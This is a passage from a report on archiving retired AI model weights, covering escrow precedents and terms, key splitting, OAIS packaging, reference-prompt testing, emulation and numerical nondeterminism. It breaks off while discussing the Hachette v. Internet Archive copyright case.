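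An archive of models could copy CLOCKSS's joint board, its high threshold for opening anything, and its rule that a publisher cannot withdraw a deposit while CLOCKSS meets its obligations. If CLOCKSS fails to fix a serious security breach within 30 days of notice, the publisher can withdraw and demand proof that CLOCKSS has destroyed the files. The security standard is too low for weights, because each library only has to protect the archive as well as it protects its own electronic files. Twelve copies are also far too many. With the invented 1 percent yearly chance of theft per copy used earlier, the chance of at least one theft over 30 years would be 97 percent.

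### Deposits of seeds and microorganisms

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in the Arctic in 2008, gives depositors much more control. It stores more than 1.3 million duplicate seed samples from gene banks around the world. Each gene bank still owns its seeds, and only it may withdraw them. The vault's staff do not open the boxes. ICARDA, an agricultural research center, began withdrawing seeds in 2015 after the Syrian civil war cut it off from its gene bank near Aleppo. It grew new plants in Lebanon and Morocco and later sent fresh seeds back to the vault.

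Developers would probably accept a sealed vault for model weights, like Svalbard's, more readily than any other kind of archive. It would protect a model from fire or war, but not from its owner, who could withdraw the deposit and delete it. In a bankruptcy, the right to withdraw would presumably pass to whoever bought the model. And since nobody would open the deposit, nobody would notice if it contained random numbers instead of the weights.

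Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, an inventor whose invention involves a new microorganism can deposit a sample to support a patent application. Applicants have to explain an invention well enough for others to reproduce it, which is hard to do in words for a new microorganism. The inventor deposits the sample with one of about 50 recognized collections, and every member country accepts that single deposit for its patent procedure. The collection tests whether the sample is alive and must keep it for at least 30 years, and for at least five years after the latest request for a sample. The depositor promises not to withdraw it during that time.

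Samples may go to the depositor, people the depositor authorizes, patent offices, and others entitled to them under patent law. In Europe, an applicant can insist that only an independent expert receIve a sample until the patent is granted. If a collection closes, the country that vouched for it must try to have the samples moved to another collection.

The treaty's fixed term and duty to find a successor would suit weights well. Handing out samples would not, because a recipient could copy the weights as easily as grow more of a microorganism. The treaty also works because inventors get something valuable in return for a deposit. AI developers can already sell their models without depositing anything, so a government might have to offer them a benefit or require deposits.

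### Escrow already on sale for AI

Some agents already sell escrow for AI systems. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* describes the usual three-party contract, with a deposit that can include model weights, training data and prompts. According to Codekeeper's *AI escrow*, the company's service copies new material every day into encrypted storage that nobody can overwrite, and checks it monthly. The page lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini among the models covered. But a business that builds a product on Claude does not have Claude's weights. It can deposit its own prompts, data and settings, but these will be of little use if Anthropic withdraws the model.

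"Escrow" can also mean something like controlled access. sysdesign-wiki's *Escrow VPC for LLM serving* summarizes a May 2026 post by the messaging company Slack about running outside models in a sealed part of a cloud. The model's provider could not see Slack's data, and Slack could not access the provider's weights. The arrangement shows that a developer will sometimes let its weights run outside its own buildings, but it gives Slack no right to the model if the provider disappears.

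No frontier developer is known to have placed closed weights with an independent agent for the benefit of historians or the public.

### Draft terms for an escrow of weights

The following terms combine the more useful parts of these precedents.

1. The developer deposits each model within 30 days of launch and registers its hash on launch day. The deposit contains the weights in the format customers used, the tokenizer, the configuration, the inference code and the system prompts. Later changes to the prompts or code go in as they happen.
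2. Before anyone seals the deposit, the agent's engineers run the model on disconnected machines at the developer's site, using only the deposited files and instructions. They compare its answers with those of the public service and record which chips and software they needed.
3. The developer encrypts the tested files while the agent watches. The agent stores the encrypted copy offline at one site, and five other parties each receive a share of the key. Any three can open the file. The five might be the developer, a national library, a university, a government safety institute and an independent trustee, and no government should control three of them.
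4. A trigger event occurs if the developer goes out of business, decides to delete the weights, fails an audit of its own copy, or is bought by a company that rejects the contract. A fixed date can be another trigger, as with government records. An independent panel has to confirm the event, and an unanswered letter never opens a deposit.
5. After a trigger event, a successor custodian named in the contract takes over the file. Customers and creditors get no copy. The successor may keep the model closed or offer controlled access, but it may not publish the weights without a separate decision by a large majority of a board on which developers and researchers have equal seats.
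6. The developer may not withdraw the deposit for at least 30 years. If the agent fails to fix a serious security breach, it must destroy its copy and prove that it has done so, and the developer must make a new deposit elsewhere.
7. If the agent fails or changes hands, the deposit moves to a replacement unless the keyholders approve the new owner.

The fifth term needs legal care. According to VITA, a customer can still enforce an escrow contract against a supplier in an American bankruptcy if the contract supports a license to use the supplier's intellectual property. A historian's archive would not normally have such a license, and creditors could argue that the weights belong to them. On the day of deposit, the developer should therefore grant the successor a license to preserve and study the model, which would bring the arrangement closer to the protected case. Even then, a court might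 treat a free license to an archive differently from one that a customer had paid for.

The second term is the most expensive, but it should not be cut, because after a bankruptcy the successor may have no engineers to ask about a missing file. Later checks are cheap because the agent can hash the encrypted copy without using the key.

### Dividing the key

In 1979 Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key among several parties so that it can still be recovered if one piece is lost. It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. If the key were simply cut into five pieces, one for each party, losing any piece would make the model unreadable.

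Suppose the secret key is the number 7. A computer chooses two other numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve:

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The five shares are points on the curve: f(1) = 12, f(2) = 21, f(3) = 34, f(4) = 51 and f(5) = 72. The key is the value at x = 0. Holders of the first three shares can recover it:

f(0) = 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Any other three shares work too, with different multipliers. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

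Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each party has a 5 percent chance of losing its share during the contract, independently of the others. The key is lost only if at least three do:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 percent

A single keyholder with the same record would lose the key 5 percent of the time. The same calculation applies to leaks, so the method reduces both risks. It helps much less if one spy agency can break into all five parties, or if they keep their shares in the same flawed brand of safe.

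The key is also vulnerable during use. Someone has to combine three shares, and the chips then hold the weights in readable form. A custodian that runs the model every day therefore gets little protection from a divided key and has to rely on the security of the room and the machines.

### Another copy to steal

Escrow gives thieves another copy to steal, but the added risk depends on how the agent stores that copy. In the earlier calculation, adding a second copy with the same yearly risk as the first raised the 30-year risk of theft from 26 to 45 percent. If the second copy is kept offline and has a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the 30-year risk is about 28 percent. The actual risk is lower still, because someone who steals the encrypted file also needs three shares of the key to decrypt it.

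While a model is on sale, the developer runs copies of it on many machines, often in other companies' data centers, so one more copy in a vault adds little to the risk of theft. After the model is retired, the working copies disappear, and the escrowed copy may be half of what remains, which makes it a larger share of the risk. By then the model is probably worth less to a thief, who could download a newer open-weight model with similar abilities. A model with some rare and dangerous skill would be an exception.

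When the risk of theft weighs against keeping a second copy of a model, a developer could rely on proof of retrievability instead, but that leaves the public with nothing if the company fails. A compromise would be to sign the contract and name the successor now, but move the file only after a trigger event. Somebody would still have to carry out the transfer, possibly in the last week of a bankrupt company, when its engineers have left and its creditors are counting the assets. For most retired models, one encrypted copy in a good vault seems worth the small extra risk of theft.

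## The OAIS standard and repository certification applied to weight files

An encrypted copy in a secure vault is useful only if someone can still work out, decades later, what its numbers mean. Digital archivists address this problem with a standard called the Open Archival Information System (OAIS). It comes from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), a group of space agencies that need to keep old measurements readable. The current version is the third edition, ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), or ISO 14721:2025. CCSDS also publishes it under its own number, according to Dublin Core's *Open Archival Information System*.

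The OAIS standard sets out duties and vocabulary but no design, so an archive can follow it with any software. The "Open" in its name refers to the public forums where people develop the standard. ISO adds that the word does not imply unrestricted access, so an archive of secret weights could comply. An OAIS archive must still make its holdings available to somebody, which rules out a sealed vault with no users.

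### Functions, packages and the designated community

In the public draft of this edition, CCSDS (2020) divides an archive's work into six functions. The right-hand column applies them to models.

| Function | Work in an archive of models |
|---|---|
| Ingest | Receive the files, check that they are complete and that the model runs, and prepare them for storage |
| Archival storage | Keep the copies, replace aging disks and repair damage |
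| Data management | Maintain the catalog |
| Administration | Negotiate with developers, set the rules and run the archive from day to day |
| Preservation planning | Watch for obsolete chips and software and recommend what to do about them |
| Access | Take requests, apply the restrictions and deliver results |

An archive can make its catalog public even if the weights are secret. Ponsard, Djambian and Poncet describe how a network of museums has combined catalog data on Europe's computing heritage in an open database, and a similar database could list retired models.

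Under OAIS, the developer delivers a submission package, the archive converts it into an archival package for storage, and users receive dissemination packages derived from the archival package. CCSDS allows a dissemination package to be the output of a program run on the stored files. An archive could therefore control access by keeping the weights and giving researchers only the model's answers.

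The archive also has to name a "designated community", the people who should be able to understand the content without help from the experts who produced it or any other named individual. The list of former engineers that seemed useful for escrow is still a sensible backup, but an archive that depended on it would not meet this requirement. CCSDS also warns that working software is harder to preserve than written information, so the archive needs a readable description of the architecture even if it keeps the inference code.

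The Digital Preservation Coalition (DPC) has doubted that this approach can work for AI at all. In a talk written for a March 2023 workshop, the speaker asked whether an archive could take in something so large and distributed, or get enough explanation from the developer. The speaker thought it might be possible only for a small, self-contained system with precise and stable requirements. A set of weights is closer to that than a search engine, the talk's main comparison, because it is a finite collection of files that no longer changes. The worry about explanation is harder to answer, because an archive cannot package information that the developer withholds. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, did not disclose the architecture, hardware or training method.

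### An archival package for one retired model

The following package is for a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each. The left-hand column uses the OAIS categories.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Content data | The weights, in 400 files of 5 gigabytes |
| Representation information | Description of the file format and architecture, tokenizer, configuration, inference code, list of required software and chips |
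| Fixity | A hash for every file and every block of weights, and a log of past checks |
| Reference | The model's full version name and a hash of the complete file list |
| Provenance | Training dates, parent models, a list of the training data, and everyone who has held the files |
| Context | Dated system prompts, filters, usage policies and test reports |
| Access rights | Who may run the model, who may inspect it, and who may decide on release or deletion |
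| Preservation objectives | Reference prompts, recorded outputs and the permitted differences |

The weights should be in a format simple enough to explain on paper. Safetensors, a common format developed by Hugging Face, is a good choice. Each file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a plain-text header, which lists the name, dimensions, number type and position of every block of weights. The weights themselves come after the header. A programmer who had never seen the format could probably write a reader for it in an afternoon.

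Representation information is whatever a reader needs to understand the stored data. It often needs explaining too. A configuration file, for example, needs a list of what its settings mean, in a language the reader knows. These explanations can stop once they rely only on what the designated community already knows. Small omissions can cause a lot of trouble. The Kikuyu and Dholuo speech models in *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* use the language code for Kenyan Swahili, because their developer started from a Swahili model. If the archive doesn't record this, a future user would naturally try the code for Kikuyu, and might blame the model for the results.

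Hashing each file separately makes repairs easier. If one file fails its check, the archive replaces 5 gigabytes from another copy instead of two terabytes. At 500 megabytes per second, checking the whole model takes:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 500 = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

A connected archive could easily check its files against their stored hashes every month. For an offline copy, somebody has to enter the vault and attach the disks. Each visit is a small security risk, so once a year may be a better interval. Hashes for individual blocks are useful after a conversion to a new file format, because they stay the same if the new format stores the numbers in the same way.

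Seles (2025) lists training data, logs, training settings, policies and vendor records among the things to preserve, and warns that they need a lot of storage. Tonkin and Tourte point out in *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems* that a data set may also change after a model has learned from it, because EU law lets people withdraw their consent to data processing. For most models, a list of hashes or document identifiers is a reasonable substitute for the data.

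*Algorithms, Archives, and the Layers We Usually Forget*, a blog post by metaarchivist, describes a similar package but puts much more emphasis on approvals, risk assessments and logs of what the system did. Metaarchivist argues that people cannot tell from a frozen model file why a system made a particular decision. That is true, but when a benefits office uses a model, for example, the logs belong in the office's own records. An archive of models could not collect logs from every customer who used one.

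The access rights should include rules for deletion. CCSDS allows deletions only under an approved policy, with a record of who deleted what and why. An archive that might have to destroy a dangerous model should therefore agree on the deletion procedure before it accepts the model.

### Reference prompts

Matching hashes show that the file is intact, but not that a new computer with updated software does the right calculations with it, which is a common worry wherever people reuse old models. *Machine-learning preservation from ATLAS' view* (Procter, 2025) discusses the difficulty of rerunning analyses that use such models years after publication at the particle physics laboratory CERN. Getting old code to run on later hardware is a separate job, but the archive needs a way to tell whether that job has succeeded.

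The 2025 edition of OAIS introduced "preservation objectives" for this purpose, which are specific tests that an archive can carry out now and repeat later. One example from CCSDS is re-performing an artistic work and comparing it with a recording of an earlier performance, which is close to what an archive would do with a chatbot.

The revived model does not have to repeat every recorded answer word for word. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different chips may add them in a different order. With rounding to three significant digits, the order changes the result:

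(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010

The errors in a language model are much smaller. But if two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny error can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Tonkin and Tourte cite research showing that the same machine-learning experiment was likely to give significantly different results on different platforms.

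A practical test could work like this:

1. While the model is still on sale, the archive and the developer choose 1,000 ordinary prompts in several languages, including some long documents.
2. On the developer's machines, they switch off the randomness in word choice and record each answer. At every step they also record the 20 likeliest next pieces of text and their probabilities.
3. They repeat the run on a second type of chip to learn how much variation is normal.
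4. They send the model another 1,000 requests that it should refuse, this time with the settings that customers used, and record how often it does.
5. After reviving the model, the archive feeds it the recorded answers piece by piece and compares the probabilities. The model always continues from the recorded text, so an early difference cannot spread through the rest of the answer.

The record is small. With answers of 500 pieces and eight bytes per entry, step 2 produces:

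1,000 × 500 × 20 × 8 bytes = 80 megabytes

The refusals need a statistical comparison. If the original model refused 90 percent of the requests, chance alone should rarely move the revived model's rate by more than:

2 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

A fall to 80 percent would mean something was wrong, perhaps a missing system prompt. Some of the recorded answers may contain dangerous instructions, so they need their own restrictions. The test covers only the chosen prompts, so a model could pass it and still behave differently on others.

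### Quantized copies and missing filters

Archivists call the features that a copy has to keep "significant properties". CCSDS gives the example of a digital book whose words and paragraphs must survive, while the rest of the formatting may change. Language models have no agreed list of such properties, and quantization shows why one would be hard to write.

Two bytes can hold 65,536 different values, and one byte can hold 256. Quantizing a model from two bytes per weight to one therefore gives many different weights the same value, and nobody can recover the originals. OAIS classes this as a non-reversible transformation. An archive can make a quantized copy that runs on fewer chips, provided it labels the copy and runs the reference prompts on it, but the copy should never replace the original. If customers used the one-byte version, however, historians need that version. For a two-terabyte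 original, keeping both takes three terabytes, which seems well worth it.

Safety filters are more complicated because the term covers two things. Some are separate programs that check the model's inputs or outputs. Removing them leaves the weights and their hashes unchanged, although the public never used the model without them. Others are refusal behaviors that the model learned in training. Removing those usually means changing the weights, which produces a different model even if it answers most questions the same way.

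The safest rule for a catalog is to treat any change to the weights as a new version and any change to the surrounding software as a new configuration. Researchers can then report exactly which combination they tested. A version without safeguards should have its own package and stricter access rights.

According to metaarchivist, the Dutch heritage institutions LIMA and Sound and Vision treat the behavior of computer-based art as something to preserve through documentation, emulation or reinterpretation. Reinterpretation may suit an installation, but it would be useless to an auditor, who needs to test the model that people actually used. The DPC talk raises a similar objection to asking a newer AI to answer in the style of GPT-4, because researchers would also have to understand how the new system misunderstood the old one.

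### Packages for historians and interpretability researchers

A historian of the 2020s mostly wants to know what the public saw. The important parts of the package are the dated system prompts, the filters, the normal randomness settings, and preferably screenshots and manuals. The historian may know nothing about programming, so the archive has to provide a chat window and explain in plain language why the same question can get different answers. The dissemination package is a set of transcripts, each labeled with the model version and settings.

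Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out how it produces its answers. They can read code, and need little help with the mathematics, but they need the unquantized weights, the name and role of every block, and a way to record intermediate results. A chat window is nearly useless to them. They would also like copies of the model from different stages of training, which can be expensive. At the earlier price of two cents per gigabyte per month, 100 such copies would cost:

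100 × 2,000 gigabytes × $0.02 × 12 = $48,000 a year

Ten well-chosen stages might be a fair compromise.

Both groups can use the same archival package, because OAIS lets an archive serve several communities and derive different dissemination packages from the same files. The archive should plan for the wider group from the start because, as CCSDS notes, explanations become harder to obtain over time. A developer's staff may forget within a year why they changed a system prompt.

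A European project may soon have to make these choices. Heise's *Humanity's Memory* reports that Internet Archive Switzerland and the University of St. Gallen are setting up a Gen AI Archive under Professor Damian Borth to preserve both models and their output.

### CoreTrustSeal and ISO 16363 audits

An archive can say it follows OAIS without anyone checking. Outside review comes mainly from two certification schemes. Two networks of data repositories set up the lighter one, CoreTrustSeal, in 2017. A repository explains in writing how it meets 16 requirements, and reviewers from the same field check its answers and evidence. The requirements include a clear mission, adequate funding and staff, a continuity plan, reliable storage and proof that files are authentic. The seal lasts three years, and well over 100 repositories have earned it. In the early years the fee was €1,000, so staff time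 was the larger cost.

ISO 16363 certification involves a full audit by outside specialists. The 2012 edition had just over 100 criteria, covering the organization and its finances, the handling of digital objects, and technical infrastructure and security. ISO's *Audit and Certification of Trustworthy Digital Repositories* (2025) revised that edition and clarified the part on risk management, among other changes. Few repositories have completed an audit. An Indian audiovisual archive received the first certificate in 2017, and the US Government Publishing Office followed in 2018. There is no standard price. Three auditors working for ten days at €1,000 a day each would cost €30,000, and the repository's own preparation could easily cost more. The total would still be small compared with the cost of keeping one large model running all year.

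Certification reviews would be useful for models because they examine the weakest parts of the developers' promises. CCSDS recommends a formal succession plan in case an archive closes, and auditors ask to see one. Anthropic has named no successor for its weights, and Altman's special hard drive has no published budget, so neither arrangement would be likely to pass.

### Theft by a foreign state

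Both certification schemes cover security, but a repository largely identifies its own risks, and most repositories worry about fire, broken disks and ordinary criminals. OAIS offers even less, since the security annex in the CCSDS draft is short and nonbinding and recommends general measures such as backups, integrity checks and control of physical access. The annex identifies no special security issue in choosing a designated community. For a dangerous model, that choice is one of the most important security decisions, because the archive has a duty to serve everyone it includes in the community.

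Fixity checks cannot detect theft, because copying the weights leaves the original files and their hashes unchanged. An archive could pass its next check even if someone had stolen a copy of its whole collection.

Good preservation practice can make theft easier. In 2014 the Center for Research Libraries audited CLOCKSS under the predecessor of ISO 16363 and gave it full marks for technology and security. Those marks were fair for a journal archive, but the twelve copies CLOCKSS keeps would be too many for closed weights. CoreTrustSeal also publishes successful applications, which helps public trust, but an attacker could learn something from them about where the files are and who looks after them.

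An archive of closed weights would therefore also need a security standard, such as the levels proposed by the research organization RAND, which rank protections by the kind of attacker they should stop. Where the two standards conflict, as they do over the number of copies, the security standard should take priority because a theft cannot be undone. For open weights, CoreTrustSeal would probably be enough.

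## Emulation and the problem of running old models

An archive can keep a model intact and still be unable to run it once the original chips and software are gone. Libraries have dealt with the same problem in ordinary programs for decades, mainly through emulation and migration. Emulation makes a modern computer imitate an old one so that old software runs unchanged. Migration changes the software or files so that they work on modern computers. Cohen notes that migration can lose some of the original's functions, and doubts that either method will work for enormous models that keep changing. But a retired model's weights no longer change, and they are easier to move to a new machine than most old programs.

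Particle physicists have kept software from old experiments running both by migrating it to newer systems and by freezing it in a virtual machine. *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (Bellis, Boyd et al., 2026) describes an example of each. Physicists on H1, a German experiment that collected data until 2007, have moved their software to successive versions of Linux since 2012 and can still run complete simulations. BABAR, an American experiment of the same era, froze its software in a virtual machine. That still works, but nearly all the servers behind it are 10 to 20 years old, several have failed, and the rest will fail without new funding. Anyone with a copy of the virtual machine could run it at home, but processing all the data takes a cluster of computers, and the BABAR team knows of no cluster open to everyone. An archive of large AI models would have the same difficulty giving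 the public access to enough computing power.

### Emulation at Yale and the Internet Archive

The Emulation-as-a-Service Infrastructure, or EaaSI (pronounced "easy"), lets libraries offer emulation without asking readers to install anything. Yale University Library leads it and builds on software from the University of Freiburg. According to State Library Victoria's *EaaSI*, the Mellon and Sloan foundations helped pay for the project when it started in 2018, and Yale now runs it as a continuing program. A library uses it roughly like this:

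1. Staff copy an old disk, bit for bit, into a single file called a disk image.
2. They choose an emulator that imitates the right kind of computer, and install the old operating system and program on a virtual hard disk. They save this combination as an "environment".
3. When a reader opens the item, a server starts the emulator with the environment and the disk image attached.
4. The server streams the picture and sound to the reader's browser, and the browser sends back keystrokes and mouse movements.

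The shared collection consists of ready-made environments. Students at the University of Maine, for example, could pick an operating system and open WordPerfect, a 1980s word processor, according to UMaine Digital Curation's *EaaSI (Emulation as a Service initiative)*. Sharing is necessary because, as the nonprofit Educopia points out, no single organization can collect every program its holdings might require. The Software Preservation Network, an association of libraries and archives, has supported the project. It tried out a hosted version with its members from February to October 2021, according to its *Exclusive SPN Hosted Emulation Services Pilot Summary*. Old programs may also have copy protection, which raises separate legal questions.

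Emulation works best for common machines. Staff from Yale and the Museum of Modern Art had much more trouble with an artwork that included old Apple hardware, as Cirella, Fox and colleagues report in *Preserving a Hardware Dependent Digital Artwork* (2023). Even with ordinary computers, archivists often have to guess which software versions a file's creator used. Galloway explains in *Archiving Digital Objects as Maintenance* that nearly every part of a system changed at its own pace, and that nobody can document every combination. A developer can spare an archive this guesswork by listing the exact software versions when it deposits a model.

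The Internet Archive also lets readers run old programs in a browser, including thousands of games, but the emulator runs on the reader's computer, which downloads a copy of the program. With EaaSI, the program can stay on the library's server while the reader sees only the screen. This difference is crucial for closed weights, because the Internet Archive's method would amount to releasing them, while EaaSI's is close to controlled access. *Providing access to email archives via remote emulation* (Gates, 2023) lists finer controls for "virtual reading rooms" among EaaSI's plans.

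### Rewriting the calculation

A copy of WordPerfect is a list of instructions for one kind of processor. Without the source code, a library generally has to emulate that processor. A model's weights contain no instructions, and the calculation that uses them is simple. A good programmer with a full description of the architecture could write a slow implementation for almost any computer in a few hundred lines. An archive can therefore migrate the inference code and keep the weights unchanged.

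Imitating the original chips would be much harder. An emulator has to perform many operations to imitate one, which hardly matters for a computer from 1985 because modern ones are so much faster. The two-terabyte model in the earlier examples needs at least 11 specialized chips. Suppose that imitating each one took the power of 100 similar chips:

11 × 100 = 1,100 chips

Chips 100 times as fast would bring the number back to 11, but the archive might wait decades for them. The archive would also need design details that chipmakers keep secret, and working copies of their proprietary libraries, the ready-made code that does the calculations quickly. A rewrite avoids these problems, but it will probably add numbers in a different order, which can change the model's answers.

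### Rounding, batch size and temperature zero

As in the earlier example with three-digit rounding, the order of addition can change the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) uses the numbers 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 as an example. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, the sum depends on which pair the computer adds first:

(0.1 − 0.1) + 0.2 ≈ 0.2002

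(0.1 + 0.2) − 0.1 ≈ 0.2012

With four-byte numbers, the two results differ only in the eighth decimal place. Chips often do part of the addition at this higher precision, but small differences remain.

Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it always choose the most likely next piece of text. The answer should then be the same every time, but it often isn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that the usual explanation, that a chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. When the company's researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, every result was identical.

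The main cause is batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Suppose each request requires adding 100 numbers. On a busy server, each core can add all 100 for one request. On a quiet server, most cores would then be idle, so the software may split the numbers into five groups of 20 and then add the subtotals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Customers can't see how busy the server is, so the change looks random to them.

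Thinking Machines Lab tested this on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the code so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

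The fix makes a model slower. In a separate test with a much smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix. That delay would matter to a company with millions of customers, but an archive with a few researchers could easily accept it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar success with another program for running models. Over 50 trials, one prompt produced as many as 18 different answers in normal mode, while every prompt produced only one in the new mode.

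*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that repeating a run exactly is a "tractable engineering problem". That seems right as long as the equipment stays the same. But Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different chip or software version may give a different result, so an archive can count on repeating its own runs exactly only until it replaces its machines.

### Trained networks at CERN

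The ATLAS and CMS experiments at CERN are working on a smaller version of this problem. Both use trained neural networks and decision trees to pick out interesting particle collisions, and other physicists want to rerun these models years later to test new theories. Most of the files are a few megabytes, so size and special chips are not the obstacle.

*Les Houches guide to reusable ML models in LHC analyses* (Araz, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) recommends ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that many programs can read, as the main choice for neural networks. It rejects Python's "pickle" format because it depends on particular versions of Python and other software. For decision trees, it also favours conversion to plain code that needs no special library.

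A good file format did not guarantee that a model would work. ATLAS published the network from one search for new particles in ONNX, and physicists added it to five public analysis programs. All five gave results that differed from ATLAS's published figures even before they applied the network, and the network's scores were also wrong. The scores were very sensitive to one input, which came from a separate ATLAS algorithm that outsiders could not run. Another ATLAS network, which took a yes or no from that algorithm, worked much better, though one program still found up to 30 percent fewer events than ATLAS had. In a third case, ATLAS published the weights and code but no description of the inputs or outputs.

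ONNX has problems of its own. *Enabling stable preservation of ML algorithms in high-energy physics with petrifyML* (Buckley, Corpe and colleagues, 2025) reports that files made with ONNX 1.18 at its default settings would not open in version 1.22.0 of the usual program for running them, even though these were for a while the latest releases of both. The paper's tool, petrifyML, converts models in older formats to ONNX or plain code. The converted models differed from the originals by less than one part in a million in ONNX, and not at all in plain code. The plain-code models were decision trees, which made an exact match easier to achieve because they mostly compare numbers and leave little room for rounding errors. Plain code also becomes unwieldy for large models. One ATLAS model with 125,000 trees would need more than 30 million lines.

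Many of the models never reached an archive. In *ML preservation*, Procter (2025) counted 32 ATLAS analyses that appeared to use decision trees, of which only seven came with weights. The weights used in at least one paper were lost within a couple of years. Procter calls containers, which package a program with the software it needs, the most "eternal" option, but they are hard to use at scale inside other tools.

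CMS has been slower to publish trained networks. Ngadiuba and Duarte (2024), in *Summary on Deep Dive*, proposed that it release simple networks in ONNX with full documentation. In *Preservation/reinterpretation efforts in CMS*, Moureaux (2025) listed what the experiment published and did not mention trained networks. Moureaux also described an excellent doctoral student who could not work out exactly what was in one of CMS's own datasets. If that can happen while the experiment is still running, an archive should not expect to reconstruct a developer's settings decades later.

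Araz and colleagues recommend storing sample inputs with the correct outputs, much like the reference prompts in an archival package. They also recommend converting the files to newer versions of the format and retesting them periodically. Both recommendations apply directly to language models. An archive of language models could also keep a slow, plainly written program that shows the whole calculation, and use it to check each faster rewrite.

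### Three standards of revival

Whether a revived model is good enough depends on what a researcher wants to find out.

| Standard | What has to match | Suitable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Identical outputs | Every piece of text | Does a logged experiment repeat exactly? Has new equipment changed the calculation? |
| Statistically equivalent behavior | Probabilities and rates, within normal variation | How often did the model refuse, make mistakes or favor one group? How did it work internally? |
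| Recognizable reconstruction | The general experience of using the product | What was it like to use a chatbot in 2025? |

Identical outputs are usually the wrong goal for a model that ran as a public service, because the service did not repeat its answers. If an archive had saved the most common answer about Feynman, another run of the original setup would have matched it only 7.8 percent of the time. At higher temperatures, the software also draws random numbers to choose each word. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this randomness from the numerical kind. Recording the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, lets a researcher repeat the draws but does not control batch size. A developer would have to log the seed, the batch size, and the exact chips and software, and the archive would have to keep those chips running.

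Statistical equivalence is enough for most scientists and auditors. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures variation in the probabilities of individual pieces of text instead of comparing finished answers. The reference prompts work the same way. Statistical equivalence is also enough for interpretability researchers if they have the original, unquantized weights, since tiny rounding errors should rarely affect their conclusions.

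This standard can also help with a disputed transcript. Suppose someone alleges in court that a retired model encouraged a dangerous act. An expert could run the alleged conversation through the revived model and measure how likely the model was to produce each piece of its supposed replies. If several pieces were extremely unlikely, the transcript is probably false or the settings are wrong. If every piece was plausible, that would not prove the conversation took place, so the court would still need the company's logs.

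A reconstruction may replace missing parts with modern substitutes, such as a redrawn chat window or a guessed system prompt. Such a reconstruction is fine for a museum or a classroom if the archive labels the substitutes. An auditor should not use it to measure how often the original product gave harmful advice, because a wrong guess about the prompt could change the result.

### Live search and connected tools

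Some products also relied on things outside the model. The easiest to revive are ordinary programs, such as a calculator or the software that runs code the model has written. An archive can keep these in an emulator or a virtual machine and connect them to the revived model. The emulated computer networks that Anderson (2020) demonstrated for EaaSI would suit this job, although Gates still listed network emulation as future work in 2023.

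Live search is much harder because the weights contain neither the web pages nor the search engine's ranking. Cohen makes a similar point about the "connectors" that link Claude to scientific databases. A list of connectors shows where a model could have looked, but not everything it read. The developer or the user has to save the results at the time.

Saved results allow a researcher to study one past session closely. The researcher gives the revived model the recorded conversation, including the search results, and checks how likely it was to respond as it did. Letting the model search freely is another matter. Suppose, generously, that it has a 90 percent chance of repeating each recorded query word for word. The chance that it repeats all 20 queries in a long session is:

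0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12 percent

In the other 88 percent of sessions, the model will eventually request something the archive did not record. The archive could search a collection of old web pages instead, but its search engine would rank them differently from the original. The physicists at CERN face the same problem when they cannot run one of an experiment's algorithms, and they sometimes train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. Araz and colleagues insist that anyone who publishes a surrogate must also measure its uncertainty. An archive could do this for a substitute search engine by rerunning saved queries and reporting how many of the original pages the substitute finds. If it finds only half of them, the revived product is a reconstruction, even if the model's weights are perfectly preserved.

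## Copyright law and the Internet Archive cases

An archive that has a model's weights and the machines to run them still needs the legal right to copy the files and to let people use them. Lawmakers have been fairly permissive about copying for preservation but much stricter about access. The Internet Archive, for example, lost a copyright lawsuit over lending scanned books.

### *Hachette v. Internet Archive*

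From 2011 the Internet Archive scanned print books and lent the scans online for free. It lent each scan to only as many people at once as it had print copies in storage, for up to 14 days, and used software meant to prevent further copying. Supporters call this controlled digital lending. In 2018 the Archive began counting partner libraries' print copies as well. Between March 24 and June 16, 2020, while the pandemic kept schools and libraries closed, it let up to 10,000 people borrow the same scan at once. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Archive offered 3.2 million copyrighted books and made about 70,000 loans a day.

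Four large publishers sued over 127 books, all of which they also sold as e-books. They won in 2023, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the decision on September 4, 2024. The Archive had relied on fair use, an American rule that excuses some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

- **Purpose.** The scans served the same purpose as the books, which was to let people read them, so the court did not consider the use "transformative". It did accept that the lending was noncommercial, which the lower court had denied.
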